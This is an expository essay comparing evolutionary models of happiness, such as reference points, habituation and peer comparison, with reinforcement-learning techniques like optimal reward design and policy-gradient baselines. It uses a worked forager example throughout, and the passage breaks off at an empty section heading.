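# Evolved preferences compared with reward normalization and intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning

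## Background: a designer who sets the reward and an agent who learns from it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. A small literature in economics describes human motivation in much the same terms. Pleasure and displeasure are the reward, a person is the agent who pursues it, and natural selection, like the engineer in machine learning, determines which events are rewarding.

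In both fields, the reward has features that would be useless to a perfect optimizer. If an agent always finds the option with the highest expected reward, adding 10 to every reward or multiplying every reward by 3 does not change how the options rank. Subtracting a neighbour's catch, which the agent cannot control, also leaves the ranking unchanged because it lowers every option by the same amount. (Adding or subtracting can matter when the agent's choices affect how many rewards it collects, for instance by ending the game early.) Yet people grow used to good fortune and compare their wages with those of their colleagues. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a draft of the article they published in 2007, note that both habits appear in young children and in every known human culture. Engineers routinely rescale the signals that train their agents and subtract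 averages from them. If these adjustments help, it must be because the agent is limited in some way.

### Selection as a metaphorical principal

Economists study such limitations with a framework borrowed from the theory of employment contracts. An employer (the principal) wants output, but a worker (the agent) knows more about the job on the day, so the employer sets a pay scheme and leaves individual decisions to the worker. In the evolutionary version, the principal is a metaphor for natural selection, the output is fitness (roughly the number of surviving offspring), and the pay scheme is a utility function, which assigns a level of satisfaction to each outcome.

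Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, set the model out in three stages. The principal knows s, the facts that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy in fatty food, and fixes the utility function in the light of them. The agent then observes t, local information such as the position of the prey, and picks the action x with the highest expected utility. Finally chance settles whatever neither party knew, and the action yields its fitness. If the agent knew both s and t, utility equal to fitness would be ideal. But no one is born knowing that the match between their own immune system and a mate's bears on the health of their children. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions about how information changes the payoff to each action, the best choice is still attainable with a utility function of the form

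U = fitness + α(x, s),

where α attaches satisfaction to the action itself. Mates with compatible immune systems apparently smell good, and a liking for that smell would be a term of this kind.

A smaller model gives a similar answer and shows more clearly where the extra term comes from. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent who can accept or reject a chance to eat. The agent succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It sees only noisy signals of p and q and must use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, however reliable the signal is. Let success be worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating an additional u. Fitness is highest if the agent accepts exactly when p − q > 0, but the agent accepts when u + δ > 0, where δ is its estimate of p − q. If its estimates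 were perfect, u should be zero and eating would be purely a means to an end. Because they are imperfect, setting u to zero is generally a mistake, and selection favours agents who enjoy eating for its own sake.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection adjusts preferences rather than correcting beliefs because preferences are far easier to adjust. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour those whose choices turn out best, however complicated the chemistry linking carrots to those outcomes. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require trial and error over a vastly larger space of possible brains. They also report an argument from the economist Arthur Robson that an agent who cared only about descendants would have too small a sample to learn from, because births are much rarer than meals.

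These models limit the agent's information, while a second family limits how well the agent can measure utility. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, first assume that the brain can produce only a bounded range of satisfaction, say between 0 and 1. This bound does no harm by itself, because any range of fitness z can be rescaled to fit the interval as A + Bz with a small enough B, which preserves the ranking of options. It becomes a problem when the agent also confuses options with similar utilities, because rescaling brings utilities closer together. Rayo and Becker derive a moving reference point, the level against which an outcome counts as good or bad, from these two constraints.

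So far, this describes only where selection would end up. Robson and Samuelson state that evolution does not literally solve a maximization problem. Treating it as if it did is a shortcut that requires utility functions to be heritable, mutation to supply a rich enough variety of them, and the fitness of each type not to depend on how common the other types are. Under these conditions, a simple process of selection raises average fitness until the type with the highest expected fitness dominates the population. The last condition matters particularly for envy, because where relative standing itself wins mates or food, an individual's fitness depends on what the others are like, and the shortcut no longer follows from this argument. Rayo and Becker add that their end point belongs to the environment of ancestral hunter-gatherers. Surroundings have since changed much faster than selection could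 follow, so a utility function that was optimal in that environment may serve its owner badly today.

### Reinforcement learning in one small example

A forager starts each day at a fork in a path. The fork is a *state*, a description of the situation that the agent uses to choose what to do. The forager has two *actions*. It can go to a nearby bush, which always gives 2 units of food and ends the outing, or take a long path to an orchard, with no food along the way. The orchard is a second state, where the forager finds 10 units of food on half of all days and none on the others. The *reward* at each step is the amount of food the forager eats at that step.

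The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 units one step away counts as 9. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it may involve chance. Suppose the forager's policy is to toss a fair coin at the fork.

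Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define the *value* of a state, V(s), as the expected return from that state under the agent's policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the forager:

- V(orchard) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- Q(fork, bush) = 2
- Q(fork, path) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
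- V(fork) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 4.5 = 3.25

The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the policy achieves on average in the same state. The path has an advantage of +1.25 and the bush has −1.25, so a forager that improves its policy will take the path more often. Lowering the discount factor γ below 0.4 is enough to reverse this, because the path is then worth less than 2 and the bush becomes the better choice.

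So far the numbers have come from someone who knows the odds. The forager has to learn them, and many algorithms do this through the *prediction error*,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state s′, minus the value predicted for the present one. Suppose that the forager begins with a guess of 0 for the orchard and corrects each guess by a tenth of the error. On the first visit it finds 10 units, the error is +10, and the guess rises to 1. On the second visit the trees are bare, the error is −1, and the guess drops to 0.9. After many visits the guess hovers around 5. From then on a full orchard produces an error of +5 and an empty one an error of −5, although no day's harvest is ever below zero. Choosing the path at the fork gives an error of 0 + 4.5 − 3.25 = 1.25, which is exactly the advantage of the path. That is no coincidence: once the values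 are right, the average prediction error after an action equals its advantage.

The prediction error at the fork occurs before the forager has eaten anything. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes a class of methods in which a rise in predicted return itself acts as a reward, so the forager can learn before it reaches the fruit. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in animals secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that has repeatedly preceded food becomes rewarding itself. Primary rewards are rewarding from the start. Barto also warns that the learning agent corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward, not to the whole animal. The reward signal comes from elsewhere in the same nervous system, where evolved circuits turn the taste of an apple into reward. This makes it reasonable to compare an engineer's reward function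 with the economists' utility function.

### The optimal reward problem

The theory of reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. In standard practice one function does two jobs: it expresses what the engineer wants, and it is the signal that the agent learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. They kept a fitness function, which scores a whole lifetime, and asked which reward would lead a given learner to the highest score. The fitness function is the *designer's objective*, and the signal is the *agent's reward*. The question has since acquired the name *optimal reward problem*, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a formula. With slightly simplified notation it runs:

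r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here R is the set of reward functions that the agent can use, and M is an environment drawn at random from the distribution P. A(r) is the agent, including its learning algorithm, when it learns from reward r, and h is the resulting history of everything the agent observes and does over its lifetime in M. F(h) is the designer's objective, evaluated on that history, and E averages over environments and over chance events within each lifetime. The reward affects the score only through the behaviour that the agent learns from it, including its clumsy early attempts.

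The formula contains two nested searches. In the *inner loop*, an agent spends its lifetime learning values and a policy for one environment. The *outer loop* compares reward functions. Singh and colleagues run the outer loop on a computer. For each reward function, they sample many environments, run a newly reset agent for a lifetime in each, and average the agents' fitness. The reward can capture what holds across environments, while the agent has to learn whatever varies between them. For example, the forager's reward could encode that fruit is good, but the forager would have to learn that the orchard lies at the end of the long path.

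Natural selection is the obvious biological outer loop, but the definition doesn't require evolution. The outer loop can also change the reward during the agent's lifetime. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward step by step while the agent is still learning.

If R includes the objective itself, translated into a reward, the best reward in R can never do worse than the objective. This is true by definition, but it doesn't explain when some other reward does strictly better. The forager example shows how that can happen. Suppose the designer wants as much food as possible, and the forager can look only one step ahead. At the fork it sees 2 units at the bush and none on the path, so it goes to the bush every day. If the designer adds a reward of 3 for reaching the orchard, whether or not there is fruit, the same forager takes the path and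 averages 5 units a day instead of 2. A forager that could plan two steps ahead would take the path without the added reward, so it would gain nothing from it.

The extra reward can also do harm. If the orchard bears fruit on only one day in ten, the average harvest there is 1 unit, and the extra reward draws both foragers away from the better bush. Whether it belongs in the optimal reward depends on how common such orchards are in P and how far ahead the agent can see. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives an example from chess. A program rewarded only for winning gets very little feedback, and it may learn faster with a further reward for capturing the opponent's queen, although the designer does not care about queens. This is close to Robson's point about births and meals.

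Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how an agent's planning depth affects which reward works best. A simulated bird hunts for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors, and the experimenters set how many steps ahead it plans. For each depth, they searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. A bird that does not plan at all behaves randomly under any reward. From depth 8 onward, the bird can see a worm from anywhere in the grid, and the reward for eating alone is optimal. At depths in between, the best mixture does much better than the eating reward alone, in some cases improving performance as much as two more steps of planning would. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an unlimited agent never needs a reward different from the objective.

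This is close to the economists' conclusion, and Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels for a related view. However, the agents differ more than the conclusions do. The agent in Rayo and Becker's model already knows how likely each harvest is under each course of action, but has trouble telling close options apart. Robson and Samuelson note that their agent could instead learn which choices bring high utility and come to act as if it knew, but they do not model the learning. Reinforcement learning is concerned with the learning itself, and a reward may be useful there merely because it makes the early part of the agent's lifetime less wasteful.

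### Three grades of correspondence

An engineering device and an evolved preference can be similar to three degrees. The strongest is a *shared equation*, where the assumptions on each side lead to the same formula and every term on one side has a counterpart on the other. The next is a *shared purpose*, where the two use different formulas to relieve the same limitation of the agent. The weakest is a *resemblance*, where the two look alike but address different problems.

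Surface similarity is a poor guide to a pair's grade. An employee who judges her salary against her colleagues' and a program that subtracts an average from its returns both perform a subtraction. How much they have in common depends on whether the subtraction acts on the reward itself or only on the learning step, and on what would go wrong without it. The same two questions apply to each pair below.

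| Device in reinforcement learning | Evolutionary counterpart |
|---|---|
| Baseline: a number subtracted from the return when the policy is updated | Happiness judged against a reference point |
| Average reward subtracted from the reward itself | Habituation to past outcomes and comparison with peers |
| Reward scaling | Bounded satisfaction and limited ability to tell close utilities apart |
| Novelty bonus: extra reward for unfamiliar states | Curiosity that fades with familiarity |
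| Discount factor, fixed or learned | Impatience shaped by the risk of dying |
| Automated search over reward functions | Selection of primary rewards such as the taste of food |
| Policy-gradient update: a small change in the probabilities of actions | Change in the frequencies of types in a population |

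## Why selection would favour relative happiness: the Rayo–Becker model

Rayo and Becker treat happiness as a measuring instrument with a short scale and limited precision. *The evolution of happiness* (Collins, 2013) recounts Arthur Robson's earlier comparison of happiness to a voltmeter, whose needle barely moves if the range is too wide and jumps to the end of the dial if it is too narrow. Robson and Samuelson trace the limits on scale and precision to *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001). Rayo and Becker built these limits into a model that can be used to calculate the instrument's best setting. The derivation below follows their 2005 drafts.

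### From a harvest to a step function

A forager observes the state of the world s, for instance where the fruit and the dangers are today, and chooses an action x. (Rayo and Robson used the same letter for facts that selection, not the agent, knows.) The harvest is

y = E[y | x, s] + z,

where z is luck, which averages zero and strikes after the choice. Its probability density has a single peak at zero and falls away on both sides, as a normal distribution does, and it is the same for every action. Selection favours a high average harvest, but the forager compares actions by their expected happiness, E[V(y) | x, s]. Happiness V depends on the harvest and not on the action, because the forager can see s and is therefore in a better position to choose the means.

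Happiness V(y) must lie between 0 and 1, and the forager cannot rank two actions whose expected happiness differs by ε or less. It therefore picks at random among all the actions whose expected happiness is within ε of the highest.

Only an action's average harvest matters in the model. Rayo and Becker give each action an efficiency score φ, which is 0 for the action with the lowest average harvest, 1 for the action with the highest, and rises linearly with the average harvest in between. In the simplest version, the lowest and highest averages stay the same from day to day, although the actions that produce them change.

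Better actions shift the whole distribution of harvests upward, so any V that rises somewhere and never falls gives them a higher expected happiness. The forager's possible choices therefore fill an interval from some lowest efficiency up to 1. The best V raises this lowest efficiency to its highest possible value, φ\*.

To find the best V, Rayo and Becker turn the problem around. Under the best V, the actions φ\* and 1 lie exactly ε apart in expected happiness. If some other V separated them by more than ε, the forager could tell them apart, and its worst possible choice would be better than φ\*. That contradicts the definition of φ\*. So the best V must also maximize the gap

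E[V | 1] − E[V | φ\*] = ∫ V(y) [ f(y | 1) − f(y | φ\*) ] dy,

where f(y | φ) is the probability density of the harvest under efficiency φ. This is easy to maximize, because V can take a separate value at each y. Wherever the bracket is positive, V should be 1, and wherever it is negative, V should be 0. The two densities are the same hump in two positions, so they cross only once, at a point ŷ between their peaks. The best V is therefore a step: 0 for harvests below ŷ and 1 for harvests at or above it.

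As ε shrinks, φ\* approaches 1 and the two humps merge. The threshold ŷ lies between their peaks, so it tends to E[y | 1], the average harvest from the best action. In this limit the forager takes the best action, so the reference point ŷ is also the forager's own average harvest.

Rayo and Becker compare the step to a bonus in an employment contract. If the employer can neither fine the worker nor pay more than a fixed maximum, the strongest incentive against slacking is to pay the full bonus whenever the result is more likely under full effort than under slightly less. A statistician using the result to decide between those two levels of effort would choose the same cutoff.

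### A worked example

Let y = φ + z, with z standard normal, and let ε = 0.01. The forager compares the best action, φ = 1, with a slightly worse one, φ = 0.9. Under a step function, expected happiness is the probability that the harvest reaches the threshold.

| Happiness function | Expected happiness at φ = 1 | Expected happiness at φ = 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 1 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.040 |
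| Step at 4 | 0.00135 | 0.00097 | 0.0004 |
| Straight line from 0 at y = −9 to 1 at y = 11 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

Only the step at 1 produces a difference larger than ε. With the step at 4, the worst action, φ = 0, has an expected happiness within 0.0014 of the best action's, so the forager cannot rank any two actions and chooses at random. The straight line covers almost every possible harvest, but it is too flat to separate these two actions. With the step at 1, the forager never picks an action below about φ = 0.975. The exact optimum for this ε is a step at about 0.987, which does almost no better.

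The forager chooses by expected happiness, which changes smoothly with φ because luck helps determine whether the forager ends up in bliss or misery. A happiness function with only these two levels is therefore less unrealistic than it looks.

### Habits and peer comparisons as moving thresholds

A forager's potential harvest changes with the weather and the forager's skill. Rayo and Becker allow V to depend on simple information that predicts this potential, and they treat each period as a separate project. The earlier result then holds in each period, so the best threshold is the average harvest from the best action, given that information.

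Suppose that y_t = φ_t + θ_t, where θ_t stands for conditions that drift over time: θ_t = θ_{t−1} + z_t. A forager that chose well last time harvested y_{t−1} = 1 + θ_{t−1}. The best action this time will also yield 1 + θ_{t−1} on average. The optimal reference point is therefore

ŷ_t = y_{t−1},

and the forager is happy exactly when it does at least as well as last time. This is habituation. If the threshold had stayed at 1 while conditions improved by 3 units, almost every harvest would clear it, and the actions φ = 1 and φ = 0.9 would differ by only about 0.0005 in expected happiness.

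When the threshold does move, the harvest differs from it only by z_t, which is pure luck. If the noise is normally distributed, a forager that always acts well is happy half the time, however rich it has become. Its happiness is volatile but keeps returning to the same average. The forager also suffers as much for bad luck as for bad decisions, because V is the same whichever one caused the harvest to fall short.

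The best threshold depends on how much of the forager's good fortune lasts. If only 80% of θ carries over to the next period, the best threshold is 0.8 y_{t−1} + 0.2, so a harvest of 6 raises it to 5. If conditions depend on several past periods, the threshold becomes a weighted combination of several past harvests, and habituation can be slower. These results assume that the forager does not hold back today to lower tomorrow's threshold.

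Envy comes from a different source of information. Let y_t = φ_t + Γ_t + z_t, where the shock Γ_t, such as a drought, hits everyone in the group equally. If everyone chooses well, and the group is large enough for individual luck to average out, the group's average harvest is ȳ_t = 1 + Γ_t. Subtracting it gives

y_t − ȳ_t = (φ_t − 1) + z_t,

from which the drought has disappeared. The optimal reference point is ȳ_t. To see how much this helps, let Γ be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. A fixed threshold at 1 then separates φ = 1 from φ = 0.9 by only 0.008 in expected happiness, less than the ε of the worked example. A threshold at the neighbours' average restores the full 0.040.

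In this model, a forager's fitness depends only on its own harvest. Outdoing the neighbours brings no mates or food, yet a forager that compares itself with them makes better choices. Rayo and Becker point out that peer comparisons would follow immediately if relative standing mattered for fitness. Their derivation does not need that assumption, which would also call into question the simplification of treating selection as a maximizer.

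When the drifting conditions and the common shock occur together, the two reference points combine into

ŷ_t = y_{t−1} + ȳ_t − ȳ_{t−1}.

Happiness now depends on how much the forager's harvest has grown compared with how much the average harvest has grown, a *difference in differences*. The threshold is y_{t−1} + ȳ_t − ȳ_{t−1}, where subtracting ȳ_{t−1} removes the common shock already contained in last period's harvest. If a forager's harvest stays at 5 while the neighbours' average rises from 5 to 8 and stays there, the threshold in the first period after the rise is 5 + 8 − 5 = 8, and the forager falls short by 3. In the next period the threshold is 5 + 8 − 8 = 5, so the forager is back at its reference point, habituated to its rank although still poorer than its neighbours. Collins describes the same mechanism in the published work of 2007, where an advance in social position brings happiness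 only briefly.

The negative sign on the neighbours' past harvest is the most distinctive prediction, and Rayo and Becker argue that surveys of income and happiness are easier to explain with it. They consider reference points of the form

ŷ_t = Σ α_s y_{t−s} + λ ȳ_t + Σ β_s ȳ_{t−s}.

If the coefficients added up to more than 1, a lasting rise in everyone's income would eventually make everyone less happy. Surveys suggest that, beyond basic needs, income matters mostly in comparison with other people's, which puts λ near 1. Habituation to one's own income must then be weak unless the β terms are negative. With λ = 0.9 and own-income habits adding up to 0.5, for example, the β terms must add up to −0.4 or less. With negative β terms, the formula can fit both strong comparison with others and strong habituation, but Rayo and Becker do not estimate β from data.

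In Rayo and Becker's formula the coefficients sum to 1, so general growth leaves happiness unchanged. This agrees with the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average reported happiness does not rise as a country becomes richer. Collins cautions that the paradox may arise only because surveys record happiness on a bounded scale, in which case the model would need adjusting.

### When happiness is costly instead of bounded

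The extreme form of the step arises because happiness costs nothing between 0 and 1. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker suppose instead that some neutral level V₀ is best for the body and that departing from it costs (1/n)|V(y) − V₀|ⁿ. They ignore the bounds and work in the limit of very small ε, where the benefit of a happiness function is the rate at which expected happiness rises with φ near the best action. The best V then maximizes

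∂E[V | φ]/∂φ at φ = 1, minus the expected cost.

Again one can choose V separately at each y. Let f_φ be the derivative of the density with respect to φ. Raising V slightly at y adds f_φ(y | 1) to the benefit. For quadratic cost, n = 2, it also adds (V(y) − V₀) f(y | 1) to the cost. Setting the two equal gives V(y) − V₀ = f_φ(y | 1)/f(y | 1), and for the standard normal noise of the worked example this ratio is y − 1. Since 1 is the average harvest from the best action,

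V(y) = V₀ + (y − E[y | 1]).

Happiness is now linear in the surprise, which is the harvest minus its expected level. This version of the model is the closest to policy-gradient learning with a baseline, which subtracts an expected return from the agent's actual return.

The straight line requires both quadratic cost and normal noise. With n = 4, happiness is the cube root of the surprise, so a surprise of 0.125 gives 0.5 and a surprise of 1 gives 1. The curve is S-shaped, steep near the reference point and flatter further away, like the value function in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of how people judge gains and losses. As n grows, the curve approaches a step again. A different noise distribution can also produce a step, even with quadratic cost. If the density falls exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, the ratio f_φ/f takes only two values, and so does happiness. The reference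 point stays at the expected harvest in all these cases, but the shape of happiness around it depends on the cost function and the noise distribution, which nobody has measured for ancestral foragers.

### How much depends on the two limits

Neither bounds on happiness nor poor discrimination does harm by itself. If happiness had no bounds, a steep enough happiness function would overcome poor discrimination. In the worked example, V(y) = y would rule out all actions with φ below 0.99, and V(y) = 100y would rule out all actions with φ below 0.9999.

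Some physical evidence supports the bounds. Robson and Samuelson cite studies in which electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres raised the firing rate of neurons roughly in proportion, until further stimulation had no effect. Rayo and Becker argue that selection did not raise this ceiling because a wider range would require more brain tissue. Once the range becomes hard to extend, they argue, selection favours making better use of the existing range. An earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004), also compares happiness to blood pressure, which varies within a healthy range according to need.

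The result doesn't depend on the fixed threshold ε, which crudely implies that people can never tell two options apart below a certain difference and always can above it. In an experiment that Rayo and Becker cite from Herbert Simon, people who compared two weights became less accurate as the weights became more similar, until they were right about half the time. The 2004 draft fits this pattern better. There the agent adds a small random error to the expected happiness of each action, and the best V is still a step at the expected harvest. The draft also reaches the same step without errors of judgement, in a version where the agent maximizes expected happiness minus the cost of effort. Because happiness has bounds, selection cannot keep increasing rewards to outweigh that cost, and the best V is the one that makes expected happiness respond most strongly to effort.

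This result depends on what information V can use. Rayo and Becker assume that V can take into account everything the agent knows about its potential harvest. If the forager knows that this is a good year but its happiness function cannot adjust for that, a single threshold will be too easy to reach. Robson and Samuelson work out a case in which the agent sees an extra shock that selection cannot tailor the utility function to. If the shock has K widely spaced possible values, the best function is a staircase with K steps, one at the expected outcome for each value. With many values it is nearly smooth. The steps share a fixed total height, so each one helps the agent less in telling good actions from slightly worse ones.

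A more fragile assumption is that luck has the same distribution whatever the forager does. With a step function, expected happiness depends only on the chance of reaching the threshold, not on how far the harvest exceeds it. Suppose that hunting a large animal yields 20 units one day in ten and nothing otherwise, while a bush always yields 1.6. The hunt averages 2 units, but with a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.6 the forager will prefer the bush. Rayo and Becker exclude such choices by assumption. Robson and Samuelson allow a more general relation between actions and fitness, and find no simple conditions that guarantee a step. They suggest that selection would tend to attach utility to goods for which high outcomes reliably indicate good choices. This is a plausible conjecture about which goods people enjoy, but they do not test it.

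Collins objects to describing natural selection as an employer. Evolutionary biologists rarely use this device, and he doubts that it is worth the extra complication. The mathematics doesn't depend on it, however. Rayo and Becker restate the argument about bounds in terms of descendants who vary, and they note that their problem has only one local optimum. Small inherited changes would therefore not get stuck at a worse happiness function.

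### Two periods: decision utility and experienced utility

Rayo and Becker's periods are separate projects, so moving the threshold in one period does not disturb choices in another. Robson and Samuelson keep the same two limits but let an early choice affect later opportunities. In slightly simplified notation, an agent's total fitness is z = z₁ + z₂, where

z₁ = f₁(x₁) + s₁ and z₂ = c z₁ + f₂(x₁, x₂) + s₂.

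The agent chooses x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. The terms s₁ and s₂ are luck, and c is the share of early success that carries over directly, as good nutrition might. Each period has its own utility function, with values between 0 and 1. As the errors of perception shrink, both functions become steps in total fitness. With f₁\* and f₂\* for the expected contributions of the best choices, the thresholds are:

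- first period: (1 + c) f₁\* + f₂\*
- second period: (1 + c) z₁ + f₂\*

The second threshold includes z₁, the result the agent actually achieved in the first period, so a good first period raises it. Let c = 0, and let the best choices contribute 5 units on average in each period. The first threshold is then 10. An agent who imagines getting 7 units and then 4, a total of 11, expects a utility of 1. But once the agent has got the 7 units, the threshold rises to 12, and the same total of 11 yields a utility of 0.

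Robson and Samuelson call the first function *decision utility*, because it guides the early choice, and the second *experienced utility*, because the agent ends up with it. The two tend to move together, but experienced utility is less extreme. If luck in both periods is standard normal, a total of 11 has a decision utility of 1 and an average experienced utility of about 0.76, while a total of 9 has a decision utility of 0 and an average experienced utility of about 0.24. Robson and Samuelson cite a study by Schkade and Kahneman that found a similar gap in real people, who expected to be happier if they lived in California, although Californians were no happier than anyone else.

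Robson and Samuelson show why selection can work against agents who foresee the change in their own utility. Suppose the best expected gain in the second period is f₂\* whatever the agent chooses first, although the action that achieves it may differ. Under the moving threshold, the agent's expected experienced utility is then ½ regardless of its first choice. An agent that foresaw this would have no reason to prefer a good first choice to a bad one, whereas an agent that expects its present standard to last will choose well.

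## Baselines and advantages in policy-gradient learning

Rayo and Becker's forager judges each harvest against the harvest it could expect. Many reinforcement learning programs make a similar comparison: they subtract a number, called the *baseline*, from the return and use the difference to adjust their policy. Programs usually do this to make the individual adjustments less noisy. The baseline does not change which policy is best, and under a simple condition it does not change the average adjustment either.

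### The estimator and the proof

Suppose that the forager at the fork follows a policy π with one adjustable parameter w:

π(path) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), π(bush) = 1 − π(path)

At w = 0 the forager tosses a fair coin, and a larger w makes the path more likely. Its expected return is J(w) = Σ π(a) Q(a), summed over the two actions. To improve, it needs to know the slope dJ/dw, but it cannot calculate the slope because it does not know Q. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate it from experience. Since dπ/dw = π × d log π/dw,

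dJ/dw = Σ π(a) g(a) Q(a) = E[g(a) R], where g(a) = d log π(a)/dw.

Here R is the return from one outing, and g(a) is the *score* of the action, the relative change in its probability when w rises slightly. The right-hand side is an average over the forager's own outings, so the product g(a)R from a single outing is an *unbiased* estimate of the slope, meaning that its average equals the slope. A policy-gradient method changes w by a small multiple of this product. If an outing involves several decisions, g is the sum of their scores. The environment's probabilities do not depend on w, so they add nothing to g.

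Williams called his family of algorithms REINFORCE and included a baseline b in it from the start. The estimate becomes g(a)(R − b), and the average contribution of b is

E[b g(a)] = b Σ π(a) g(a) = b Σ dπ(a)/dw = b × d(1)/dw = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for every w. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain the same fact using covariance. Because the scores average zero, the slope equals the covariance between return and score, and adding a constant to the return doesn't change that covariance.

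The proof requires the baseline b to be independent of the current action, given the state. The baseline may depend on the state or on earlier episodes, but not freely on the current return. If b were equal to R, for example, every update would be zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that breaks this condition biases the gradient and can make the policy converge to a worse solution.

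### What a baseline does to the noise

At w = 0 the score is +½ for the path and −½ for the bush. The bush returns 2. The path returns 9 on days when the orchard has fruit (10 units, discounted once) and 0 on the other days, or 4.5 on average. The true slope is therefore ½ × 4.5 × ½ − ½ × 2 × ½ = 0.625. A single outing gives one of three estimates:

| | Path, fruit (¼ of outings) | Path, no fruit (¼) | Bush (½) | Average | Variance |
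|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 4.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.625 | 5.17 |
| Baseline V(fork) = 3.25 | 2.875 | −1.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.53 |
| 100 added to every return, no baseline | 54.5 | 50 | −51 | 0.625 | 2,668 |

The baseline removes about half the variance. The rest comes from chance variation in the orchard, which no constant baseline can remove. In the bottom row, every return includes a large sum unrelated to the choice. The slope is the same, but the forager would have to average about 6,800 outings to bring the standard error of its estimate down to the size of the slope. It needs about 13 outings with the original returns and six or seven with the baseline.

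Noise of this kind can also change where learning ends. Without a baseline, a trip to the bush gives an update of −1, which makes the bush more likely next time although it is the worse choice. A run of early trips to the bush can therefore lead to more of them. Williams describes the same problem in a unit with two possible outputs and a reward that is always positive. With b = 0, the unit has some chance of settling permanently on the worse output. If each output always earns the same reward, any baseline between the two rewards ensures that every update makes the better output more likely. Williams reports a related failure in a program that searches for the top of a hill by sampling points from a normal distribution. With non-negative rewards and no baseline, the distribution can shrink to a single point before its centre reaches the top of any hill.

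### The best baseline, and why programs use V(s)

Finding the baseline with the least variance takes one line of calculus. The variance of the estimate is E[g²(R − b)²] minus the square of the true slope, which does not depend on b. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b\* = E[g² R] / E[g²].

This baseline is the average of the returns, each weighted by its squared score. (With many parameters, g² is the squared length of the score vector.) *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) derives it for tasks in which the agent may see only part of the state, and shows that any other constant b adds E[g²](b − b\*)² to the variance.

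With two actions, b\* weights the return from each action by the probability of the *other* one. If the forager chooses by coin toss, this makes no difference, and b\* = V(fork) = 3.25. But suppose the forager has learned to take the path 90% of the time. Then V(fork) = 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.25, whereas b\* = 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.25. The variance is 0.64 without a baseline, 0.54 with V(fork) and 0.18 with b\*, so the value of the state now helps very little. The rare trips to the bush have a score of −0.9, against 0.1 for the path, so a poorly fitting baseline adds the most variance on those trips, and b\* is close to the bush's return.

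Several recent papers, including *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), nonetheless call V(s) the variance-minimizing baseline without qualification. *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (2026) adds the missing condition that two quantities be uncorrelated. In the formula for b\*, these are the return and the squared score. Greensmith and colleagues likewise find that the average return is a good constant baseline when the two are nearly independent.

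Programs use V(s) mainly because it is easier to learn than b\*, since it requires only a prediction of the return, while b\* also requires the size of the score. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes V(s) as a heuristic that is easy to approximate and still removes much of the variance. Using V(s) instead of b\* may make little difference in practice. Williams cites 1990 simulations by Peter Dayan in which the variance-minimizing baseline made learning only slightly faster than the mean reward did. Greensmith and colleagues report improvements from learning a better baseline but call their experiments preliminary.

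Subtracting V(s) from the return also gives an estimate of the action's advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes replacing the part of the return after the first step with the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′). This turns the estimate into the prediction error. At the fork, taking the path then gives 1.25 whether or not the orchard has fruit, which removes that source of chance from the update.

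This gain has a price. If the forager still believes the orchard to be worth 1, the prediction error for the path is 0.9 − 3.25 = −2.35. That is worse than the −1.25 for the bush, so the forager learns to avoid the path. A wrong V(s) used as a baseline only affects the noise, but a wrong V(s′) used in place of the return can reverse the direction of learning. *Generalized advantage estimation*, which John Schulman and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s, lets the engineer choose a compromise. It adds up the prediction errors δ of successive steps:

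δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only the present prediction error counts. With λ = 1, the sum equals the return minus V(s). On a day with fruit, the sum for the path is 1.25 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.75, which is the return of 9 minus the V(s) of 3.25. Compared with λ = 0, intermediate values make the sum depend more on whether the orchard happens to have fruit and less on the forager's estimate of the orchard's value.

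### Several answers to one prompt

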